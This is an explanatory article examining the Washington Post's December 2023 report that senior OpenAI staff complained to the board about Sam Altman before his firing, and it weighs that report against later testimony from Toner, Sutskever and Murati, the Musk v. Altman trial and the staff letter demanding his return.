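# The Washington Post report that OpenAI leaders complained about Sam Altman before his 2023 firing

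## What did the Washington Post report, and on what evidence?

On 8 December 2023, the Washington Post reported that senior staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had told its board of directors that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was psychologically abusive. The newspaper's sources called these complaints a major factor in the board's decision to fire him on 17 November. By then Altman was back in the job, three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board, and none of them had publicly explained exactly what he had done wrong.

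### The board and the firing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders expected to need huge sums of money, so they set up a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' profits. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose primary duty was to the aims of OpenAI's charter.

This gave the directors unusual power. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out a board that makes a bad decision, and large investors often hold seats on it. A few days after the firing, Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had no seat despite investing $13 billion in OpenAI. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told him that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". The arrangement no longer exists. OpenAI's *Our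 structure* now lists an OpenAI Foundation and an OpenAI Group, which resulted from a later recapitalization.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. The three insiders were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the outside directors formed the majority that removed Altman.

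The directors fired Altman by video call. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that, by Brockman's account, they asked Altman to join a meeting at noon on Friday 17 November and left Brockman out of it. Sutskever told Altman he was fired. Shortly afterwards, in a separate call, Sutskever told Brockman that he had lost his board seat too, though the board wanted him to stay on as president. Brockman quit the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard about the firing a minute before the public did.

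The board gave a brief public explanation through OpenAI (2023). It said it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. OpenAI declined to tell reporters what he had been less than candid about.

The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft moved to hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the staff letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back and the board resigned, and Sutskever changed sides and joined the call. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman reinstated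 as OpenAI CEO with new board*). Press accounts usually put the return at five days after the firing.

D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. In messages to staff, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened. On 8 December, the day of the Post report, Taylor named the two lawyers who would run it, both from the firm WilmerHale.

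### What the Post reported

Nitasha Tiku wrote the article under the headline "OpenAI leaders warned of abusive behavior before Sam Altman's ouster", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing* (2023). The legal-technology site published this item the same day and relayed the article's main claims at length.

By that account, a small number of senior leaders, some of whom ran large teams, went to the board in the autumn of 2023 with concerns about Altman. They alleged that he had been psychologically abusive and had set employees against each other, and that this had caused pockets of chaos and delay inside the company. The board also had reports from several employees who feared retaliation. One, who had given Altman critical feedback, told the board that he responded with hostility and then undermined the employee within their own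 team. This is the only specific incident involving a staff member in the coverage, which doesn't give the employee's name or a date.

The complaints apparently resembled some of the directors' own dealings with Altman over the years. Several directors believed, for example, that he had lied to them while trying to get Toner off the board after she published a paper critical of OpenAI. The directors had already been debating whether the board could hold him to account when the complaints arrived, and Gizmodo's *New Report Accuses Sam Altman of Being a Terrible Boss* gives the same order of events.

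The complaints then prompted a review of Altman's conduct. Directors weighed the devotion he inspired in parts of the company against the risk of losing key leaders who found him highly toxic to deal with. (The staff letter soon showed that they had badly misjudged this devotion.) The directors came to think that his behaviour would make it impossible for the board to oversee him. According to the sources, this was at least part of why they fired him.

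The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster* retells some of this differently. It says the board decided that Altman would be too difficult to manage, which is a milder and rather different charge. Many chief executives keep their jobs despite being difficult to manage, but a board cannot do its job if it cannot find out what its chief executive is doing. The same item describes Toner as "condemning" OpenAI in her paper, while Gizmodo calls the paper moderately critical.

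The allegation of abuse came from employees. Both eDiscovery Today and Fudzilla's *Altman may not have been as beloved by staff as claimed* (2023) relay the Post's statement that board members did not themselves describe Altman's behaviour in those terms. From the December 2023 reporting, it is unclear whether "psychologically abusive" was a complainant's own phrase or someone's summary of a longer conversation. Tiku attributed it to people who knew the board's thinking, and eDiscovery Today relays the passage without quotation marks around the phrase. The quotation marks in The Daily Beast's headline may mean only that the outlet was quoting the Post. Toner later said on a podcast that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" to the board, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*.

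### Two unnamed people

The central claims rest on two people familiar with the board's thinking, who spoke anonymously because the matter was sensitive. Each could be a director, an adviser or a confidant, and the description doesn't show whether either had ever watched Altman deal with his staff. Gizmodo and The Daily Beast both call them people with knowledge of the situation, which leaves out their connection to the board. None of the outlets mentions a complainant who described the abuse to Tiku directly.

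The Post report is still fairly good evidence that senior staff complained to the board and that the directors took the complaints seriously. A reporter who grants anonymity normally knows who the source is and can judge whether they were in a position to know what happened. An account is also more reliable when two people agree on it. People close to a board are well placed to know who came to see the directors, what the directors discussed afterwards and what reasons they gave each other.

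The report is much weaker evidence that Altman did what the complainants alleged. An employee described an experience to a director, and someone familiar with the director's thinking then described it to a journalist. Detail and context can be lost at each step. The four directors had also just lost a very public fight, after days of criticism for giving no specific reasons, and a story in which senior staff had brought them serious complaints made their decision look much better. This doesn't mean the sources lied, but two people on the same side of a dispute can agree and both be biased, and readers had no way to check.

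The Daily Beast, Gizmodo, eDiscovery Today and Fudzilla all repeated the Post's article, so their coverage relies on the same two people and doesn't corroborate the claim.

The sources made claims both about what happened and about what it caused. Documents or witnesses could confirm or disprove the claims about what happened, which were that leaders went to the board, that an employee reported hostility and that directors reviewed Altman's conduct. The claim about a review already had some support on the record, since the board had mentioned a review process in its announcement on 17 November, although it did not reveal what had prompted the review.

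The claims about cause are harder to test. Whether the complaints were "a major factor" depends on how four people weighed their reasons, and an outsider can report only what those people said about it. A major factor also need not be the main one, and "at least partially motivated" allows for almost any other motive. Since the directors were already worried about holding Altman to account, the complaints may have persuaded a board that was leaning towards removing him, or they may have confirmed a decision it would have made anyway. The reporting is consistent with both possibilities.

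The claim that the board fired Altman because it could no longer oversee him is better supported than the claim that it acted on complaints about him. When the directors announced the firing, they said his lack of candour in his communications with them hindered their ability to do their job. They did not mention staff grievances. This omission is only mild evidence against the Post's sources, though, because a board that wanted to protect frightened employees would be unlikely to mention them in a press release.

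The coverage presents Altman's side only through a post on X, in which he wrote of "real misunderstandings" with board members and of wanting to learn from the experience. He neither admitted nor denied anything in that remark about his treatment of staff.

### Bloomberg's report of the same day

Within hours of the Post report, Bloomberg News published its own account, *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), which acknowledges the Post's. Bloomberg Law's copy is timestamped 12:36 a.m. UTC on 9 December, which was still the afternoon of 8 December in San Francisco.

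Bloomberg had its own source for the complaints, a person familiar with the directors' thinking, who said the board had heard from some senior executives who had issues with Altman. The same person said employees approached directors warily because they were scared of what might happen if Altman found out they had spoken against him. Bloomberg credited the Post with having already reported some details of the unrest among employees. Fudzilla later included the passage about wary employees in its summary of the Post report without crediting Bloomberg, so readers could easily mistake it for part of Tiku's story.

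In both accounts, senior people took concerns about Altman to the board, some staff feared him, and some directors believed that he had misled them during the attempt to remove Toner. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that its version of those conversations "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". In both accounts, the directors also worried that they could not supervise Altman if they could not get a clear picture from him.

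The two reports differ on how much the complaints mattered. Bloomberg's long article gives the executives' complaints a single paragraph and does not describe them as the trigger for a review or as a major factor in the firing. It contains no allegation of abuse and nothing about Altman setting employees against each other. Several people told Bloomberg that the decision was the culmination of months of concern about Altman's manoeuvring and his lack of openness with directors. One of them said that board members had begun discussing his removal earlier in the autumn.

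Bloomberg's report only partly corroborates the Post's. Its source on the complaints was one unnamed person, described in almost the same terms as the Post's two, and may have been one of them. Even if it was somebody else, all three were close to the board. The safest reading is that people around the directors consistently said that executives had complained and that staff were afraid. Only the Post's two sources gave the harsher details or said that the complaints did much to bring about the firing.

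In its reply to Bloomberg, OpenAI did not deny that anyone had complained. A spokesperson stressed that after the firing the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman to return and for the board to resign, and called him an effective chief executive who is "open to different points of view". This is evidence of what the company's leaders wanted in late November, when OpenAI was close to losing most of its staff, but it does not settle what some of them had told directors earlier in the autumn. If any of the complainants were on that leadership team, they asked for Altman's return within weeks of complaining to the board about him.

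## Who complained, and does later testimony bear the report out?

Toner described the complaints on the record on 28 May 2024 in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She was not under oath. As one of the directors the executives had spoken to, she was a first-hand witness to what they told the board, but she was repeating what she had heard about what Altman had done to them.

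By her account, two executives began telling directors about their experiences with Altman, which they had not felt comfortable doing before, in a series of conversations, mostly in October 2023. They said that they couldn't trust him, that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and that he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he could or would change.

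Toner also said that the executives themselves "used the phrase psychological abuse", the harshest phrase in the Post report. The December 2023 coverage had left its source unclear.

The two executives sent directors screenshots and other documents about incidents in which they thought Altman had lied or manipulated people. Toner, who said the executives had "since tried to kind of minimize what they told us", mentioned these documents to show that the conversations had been serious. Six months after the firing, a director who acted on the complaints and the people who made them apparently disagreed about how serious the complaints had been. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since Toner had lost her board seat over the firing and anyone still working under Altman had an interest in playing down the complaints.

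As OpenAI's chair, Taylor sent the podcast a statement in reply. Zeff (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, reported that Taylor was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the subject, and that Taylor cited the WilmerHale review of the firing. The parts of the statement that Zeff quotes do not deny that executives had complained.

### Who the two executives probably were

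Toner did not name the two executives. They were most likely Murati and Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director. The New York Times reporter Mike Isaac (2024) had already posted in March that Murati approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. By June 2025, Fortune (2025) was listing both among the executives who, according to press reports, had questioned whether Altman was suited to the job. Sutskever later testified that he gave directors a file of screenshots and that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, which fits Toner's description of two executives with documents.

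It is still an inference that Toner's two executives were Murati and Sutskever. If they were, she called Sutskever, a fellow director, an "executive", which was accurate but a little odd. The group in the Post report may also have included more people than these two, since the Post's sources described a small number of senior leaders and, separately, several employees who feared retaliation. If Murati and Sutskever were among those leaders, any others remain unidentified.

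### The Sutskever memo

On 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified in a deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial) for Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about a 52-page memo on Altman that Sutskever had written for the outside directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever wrote on the memo's first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Sutskever agreed that this had been his view at the time.

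The memo grew out of conversations Sutskever was already having with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the memo only to those three, using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman.

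Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had already decided that Altman should go when directors asked him for supporting screenshots, so he was likely to choose ones that helped his case. That doesn't make the screenshots false, but the directors were reading an argument for dismissal that Altman had no chance to answer.

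OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where the memo's contents came from, and he very often named Murati. For example, Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever had also written that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Murati had told him this too, and it had not occurred to him to check with Brockman.

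"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. He criticized his method but did not retract his claims. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one of the episodes he had taken from Murati, he said no.

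### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. They described roughly 70 pages of memos by Sutskever, which drew on Slack messages and human resources documents, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. That total includes memos about both Altman and Brockman, so it doesn't conflict with the 52-page document in the deposition, which was the one about Altman. The Brockman memo presumably accounts for most of the difference.

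The reporters spoke to Altman and more than a hundred people connected to him. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview about the article, Marantz said that he and Farrow found many small incidents that, taken together, had convinced people like Sutskever that Altman could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. He said the memos did not contain one damning fact, though people in Silicon Valley had wondered for years whether they did.

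Farrow said most of their sources had found they could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. In one story, Altman let colleagues believe he was a champion ping-pong player but turned out to be among the worst in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke. Farrow's view was milder than that of the harshest critics, some of whom called Altman sociopathic. He thought Altman's wish to please people explained much of his behavior.

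None of these interviews was sworn, but the investigation drew on a much wider group than the Post's two sources. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the investigation's documents included memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI years before the firing to found its rival Anthropic. By 2026 Amodei had a competitor's reasons to think badly of Altman, though he was still an OpenAI employee when he had the experiences he complained of. He and most of Farrow's sources alleged deception, which is a different charge from abuse.

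### What witnesses said at the trial

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and on 6 May the jury watched Murati's recorded deposition. She was the first likely complainant whose sworn account of Altman's conduct reached the jury. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she said he was "creating chaos", was at times deceptive with her and others, pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her role. Her main concern was that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider, gives the phrase as "a completely different thing", a slightly weaker charge. It also reports her saying that Altman had trouble making big, controversial decisions and tended to tell people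 what they wanted to hear.

Murati gave one example of a false statement by Altman. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, he told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. A lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, and she said no.

Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she was among those who told directors he should go. Sutskever said at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both statements can be true, since people can discuss removing a boss without deciding to do it, but she and Sutskever evidently remember or describe her position differently.

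Toner's recorded testimony, as reporters relayed it, was much more restrained than her podcast interview. She said senior executives had expressed "serious concerns" about Altman before the vote, according to a local court report, Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. McCauley's recorded testimony followed on 7 May. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and said senior leaders' concerns were one of several "buckets of concerns" the board had, Piedmont Exedra reported. The board was also hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. McCauley could speak from her own experience about whether the board trusted Altman, but by her own description she knew about the staff culture because people had told the board about it.

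Sutskever testified in person on 11 May and confirmed the memo's main charges. *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he collected evidence for the board for about a year. He had described a smaller effort in his deposition, saying that he had considered the removal for at least a year but put the screenshots together after directors asked for them. He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He had a lot to lose if his testimony damaged the company, so he is less likely to have exaggerated in court. However, he could hardly have disowned a document that the lawyers had in front of them.

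### The verdict

The jury did not decide whether any of this was true, because the case ended before jurors could consider its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors found on 18 May, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, but she was talking about the deadline, not Altman's honesty. Musk said he would appeal.

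Even a verdict on the merits would probably not have settled whether the complaints were true. Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and a jury could have found for either side without deciding how Altman treated his executives. OpenAI's victory is therefore not evidence that the complaints were false, and the weight of the testimony depends on the credibility of each witness.

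### How well the testimony matches the Post report

The best-supported allegation is that Altman set employees against each other. Murati, who had worked directly under him, and Sutskever both swore to it. Sutskever gave one example from his own experience, saying Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. His other examples are weaker. He heard from Murati that Altman had pitted her against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Another example concerned Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, which sounds as much like indecision as a deliberate attempt to start a fight.

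The Post's sources also described pockets of chaos and delay. Murati's testimony directly supports the claim of chaos, but there is less evidence of delay. Sutskever's memo described a loss of trust and productivity, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), and a chief executive who avoids big decisions will presumably slow other people's work. But the trial coverage doesn't identify a project that ran late because of Altman's conduct.

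The allegation that Altman was dishonest has the most witnesses. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all made it under oath. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, made a milder version, testifying that several incidents had worried her about Altman's candour. She did not rely on Murati or Sutskever for this, but she was not a disinterested witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Her main example, a proposed energy deal with a company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, was also weak, since both men had disclosed their interests to the board and did not vote.

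Murati's story about the safety board is a more serious example. Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, about a model called GPT-4 Turbo. He got the screenshots from Murati. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." The memo therefore does not independently support Murati's testimony on this point. Toner gave evidence of her own, testifying that Altman told the board the model needed no safety review, but she could not say from her own knowledge what he had told Murati.

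The retaliation claim has less support. Sutskever's memo contained a section titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" and a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman. This resembles the one specific incident in the Post report, in which an employee gave Altman critical feedback and he responded with hostility and then undermined them. No source confirms that Murati was that employee, and the match is imperfect because Sutskever called the retaliation subtle, while the Post described open hostility. Murati testified under oath that Altman undermined her, but in the accounts of her testimony she does not say he did it to punish her for criticism. Toner, relying on what staff had told her, said on the podcast that they had seen Altman retaliate against others and had experienced it themselves.

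The claim of psychological abuse has the weakest support. It rests on the Post's unnamed sources and Toner's unsworn recollection of what two people told her. No witness uses the phrase in Reuters' or Piedmont Exedra's coverage of the trial, and it does not appear in Sutskever's published deposition. The phrase is also more a judgement about conduct than a description of it. Murati described a boss who contradicted himself from one person to the next, set colleagues against each other and weakened her position. Some people who worked under that for years would call it abuse, and others bad management. Her testimony helps explain why an executive might have chosen the word, but it doesn't show that the word was fair.

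### How many independent witnesses are there?

When the same allegation appears in several accounts, it may come from just two people, Murati and Sutskever. Murati told Sutskever about incidents and gave him screenshots, which he put into a memo for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Toner testified that Sutskever's confiding in her was a starting point for the decision to fire Altman, so his concerns, and through him Murati's, shaped what the directors believed from early on. People familiar with the directors' thinking then spoke to the Post, Toner spoke to a podcast, both women testified, and the New Yorker's reporters read the memos.

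Some of the evidence comes from outside this chain. The directors had their own dealings with Altman, Amodei had grievances from years earlier, and many of the people Farrow and Marantz interviewed were presumably describing their own experiences. Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether Altman told the truth. The sworn evidence about how he treated his executives comes mainly from Murati and Sutskever, who had talked to each other at length about removing him.

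The directors could have consulted more people in 2023. Sutskever suggested in the memo that they might want to talk to others at OpenAI, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named Diane Yoon as someone who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. He did not speak to Yoon himself, and he could not recall discussing with the other directors whether to approach the people he had named. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

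## If senior staff complained, why did almost everyone demand Altman's return?

On 20 November 2023, three days after the firing, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter to the directors, who they believed "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They demanded that all the directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd, and that Altman and Brockman return. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the full letter.

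Most of the letter concerns what the directors had done since Friday. The signers wrote that the leadership team had repeatedly asked for specific facts behind the allegations, and that the board had never given any written evidence. They objected that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days. By their account, the directors had also told senior managers that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's charter, since the nonprofit owed its duty to its mission and not to the company, but it must have alarmed people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

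The letter does not defend Altman's honesty or mention how he treated his staff, so an employee who thought he was a bad manager could sign it without contradiction.

The signers said that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, and would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for every OpenAI employee. Neowin reported nearly 500 signatures, and Fung's CNN article, *505 OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reported slightly more. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported that more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed by early evening on the US East Coast. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* put the total at 747, or 97% of the staff, by the end of Monday.

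### OpenAI's argument

In its reply, OpenAI relied on this support, above all the senior leadership team's unanimous request for Altman's return. The spokesperson told Bloomberg News that it showed he "demonstrates care for his team".

This argument is stronger than it may look. Senior leaders worked with Altman directly, so they knew more than the outside directors about how he treated people. By the signers' account, the leaders had also spent the weekend listening to the board's concerns. If Altman had made their working lives miserable, the firing was a chance to be rid of him while the board took the blame. Yet they asked for him back, even though they could have left. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match the pay of OpenAI's researchers, and The Irish Times quotes an investor who said that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

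Some of the loyalty was real. Brockman quit in solidarity, and three top researchers soon followed him. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so these departures are stronger evidence of loyalty than any signature. In the Wall Street Journal's podcast *Artificial* (2024), the reporter Keach Hagey called Altman "a very inspiring leader" and said that staff believed they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology and wanted to build it under him. She said another reason was that they were about to sell their shares.

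### A board that gave no reasons

About two hours after the announcement, OpenAI held an all-staff meeting. Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific incident had led to the decision, and Sutskever replied that he could not give details. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in China Entrepreneur magazine's *How Did a CEO Ousted for "Lack of Trust" Return to the Board?* (2026). Nadella, who was outside OpenAI, said at the trial in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about Altman's lack of candour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

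The outside directors had written evidence in the Sutskever memo. But many of its screenshots came from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and releasing it would probably have exposed her. The directors needed to explain why they had fired a popular chief executive, but they couldn't easily do so without identifying staff who feared retaliation.

McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported. Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence that the calls took place. If they did, many employees heard a dramatic story from Altman's side and almost nothing from the board.

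Employees also had good reason to fear that OpenAI would collapse. Customers were contacting its rivals Anthropic and Cohere, and investors were exploring legal action against the board. According to Gizmodo (2024), Toner later said that people inside the company were told they had two options, Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction. She said these were never the only options, and pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither.

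A sceptical essay, *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, replies that the choice was stark mainly because so many employees had threatened to quit. That seems right, and it means each new signature made a collapse more likely if the board held out, which gave the next person more reason to sign. By Monday night the danger was real, though Altman's allies may have exaggerated it on Saturday.

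### The tender offer

OpenAI's employees were also weeks away from a large payout. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer in which outside investors would buy existing shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That was roughly three times its $28 billion valuation in a funding round that April, according to HRKatha.

*OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in its final stages when the board fired Altman, and that his firing put it in doubt. The sale was back on track once he was reinstated. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) put its size at up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. CNBC (2023) confirmed at the end of November that the valuation had not changed, and staff got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to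 decide whether to sell.

If employees had sold the whole $1 billion, the average would have been about $1.3 million for each of the 770. The real average was probably lower because other investors could sell too. Long-serving staff with more shares stood to gain far more than recent hires, and the Post report raised this financial motive for experienced employees, according to The Daily Beast.

The threat to leave also looks odd financially, because moving to Microsoft would have put the same payout at risk. Business Insider, which interviewed current and former staff, reported in December 2023 that the threat was largely a bluff. According to Sohail's summary of the interviews, *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for lost equity, typically worth $2 million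 over four years. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake.

Nadella testified that Microsoft was ready to absorb OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reported. The directors had no safe way to find out whether the employees would follow through on their threat to leave.

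The tender offer gave nearly every employee with shares a reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him, but it doesn't show how many signed for that reason. Someone who admired Altman, feared a collapse and wanted to sell some shares may not have known which of these motives was decisive.

### Pressure to sign

The Post also reported on posts on Blind, an app where workers discuss their employers anonymously, in which people identified as current OpenAI employees described peer pressure to sign. This is weak evidence because the Daily Beast's summary doesn't say how many people posted or what the pressure was, and people who resented signing had more reason to post than those who signed gladly. A handful of such posts would be unsurprising in a company of 770 even if nearly everyone had signed freely.

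Better evidence of pressure comes from a named person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, who did not sign the letter. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that he agreed the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for the new board to be independent, and that he said there was pressure to sign. Some of Business Insider's interviewees also said they had felt pressured. Even Sutskever, a director, came under growing pressure from staff over the weekend to change sides, according to the Irish Times, which cites people familiar with the situation.

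Toner said that employees who had had terrible experiences with Altman were afraid to oppose his return, because he might come back and make their lives miserable. The letter would have increased that fear. Once 700 people had signed, the few who hadn't were easy to identify, and anyone who had complained to the board in confidence would not have wanted to be among them. This explanation is plausible, but no employee has publicly confirmed signing out of fear of Altman.

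Unless at least 362 of the 747 signers acted out of pressure or fear, more than half of OpenAI's 770 employees signed willingly. Nothing in the reporting suggests coercion on that scale.

### Sutskever, Campbell and Murati

Three signers later explained themselves under oath or in public, and none of them said that Altman had been a good boss.

When Sutskever changed sides on Monday, he wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He testified in May 2026 that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). WIRED quoted him as saying of OpenAI, "I felt like I put my life into it." He regretted what the firing had done to the company and blamed the board for taking poor legal advice, but he did not withdraw his allegations about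 Altman.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave the jury a different reason for signing. She said she signed only because she expected OpenAI's staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft was even less likely to be devoted to safety. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she saw Altman's return as the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. She was a witness for Musk, and her answer suited his side. But her reason is coherent, and it shows that even someone who shared the old board's priorities could want its decision reversed. She also worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety, Piedmont Exedra reported.

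Murati's position is the least clear. According to China Entrepreneur magazine, on the evening before the firing she agreed to become interim chief executive and told the directors she was confident she could explain the change to other executives and to Microsoft. The magazine also reports that she was the first to sign the letter. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report her testimony that she had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation and wanted Altman to continue, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She stood by her criticisms of him in the same deposition.

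Murati may not have changed her position at all. In a 2024 message to staff, quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, she said that directors had approached her for feedback, that Altman already knew everything she told them, and that she had not supported their actions. Toner, however, testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that the outcome depended on her.

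In June 2026, Murati told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to ifeng Tech's *Former OpenAI CTO Recalls Altman's Removal* (2026). She had tried to bring Altman back. Asked at the same event whether she still trusted him, she sidestepped the question, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*.

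All three gave these explanations long afterwards, and saving the company is a more flattering motive than protecting one's shares. But the explanations fit the letter they signed, which was mostly about the damage the board was doing.

### Complaints from a few, signatures from hundreds

The Post's sources described only a few complainants. If there were 20 in all, which is probably generous, they would have made up less than 3% of the staff. Even if all of them had refused to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, 750 other people could have signed, three more than the number who did. Murati and Sutskever both signed, which makes the complaints even easier to reconcile with the number of signatures.

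The letter is good evidence that most staff preferred Altman's return to what the board was offering, which was a third chief executive in three days, no explanation and perhaps no share sale. It doesn't show whether the complaints were true, because hundreds of people would probably have signed either way. Most of the signers had never seen the evidence, and the most serious allegations concerned how Altman treated a few executives, which an engineer several levels below them would rarely have witnessed.

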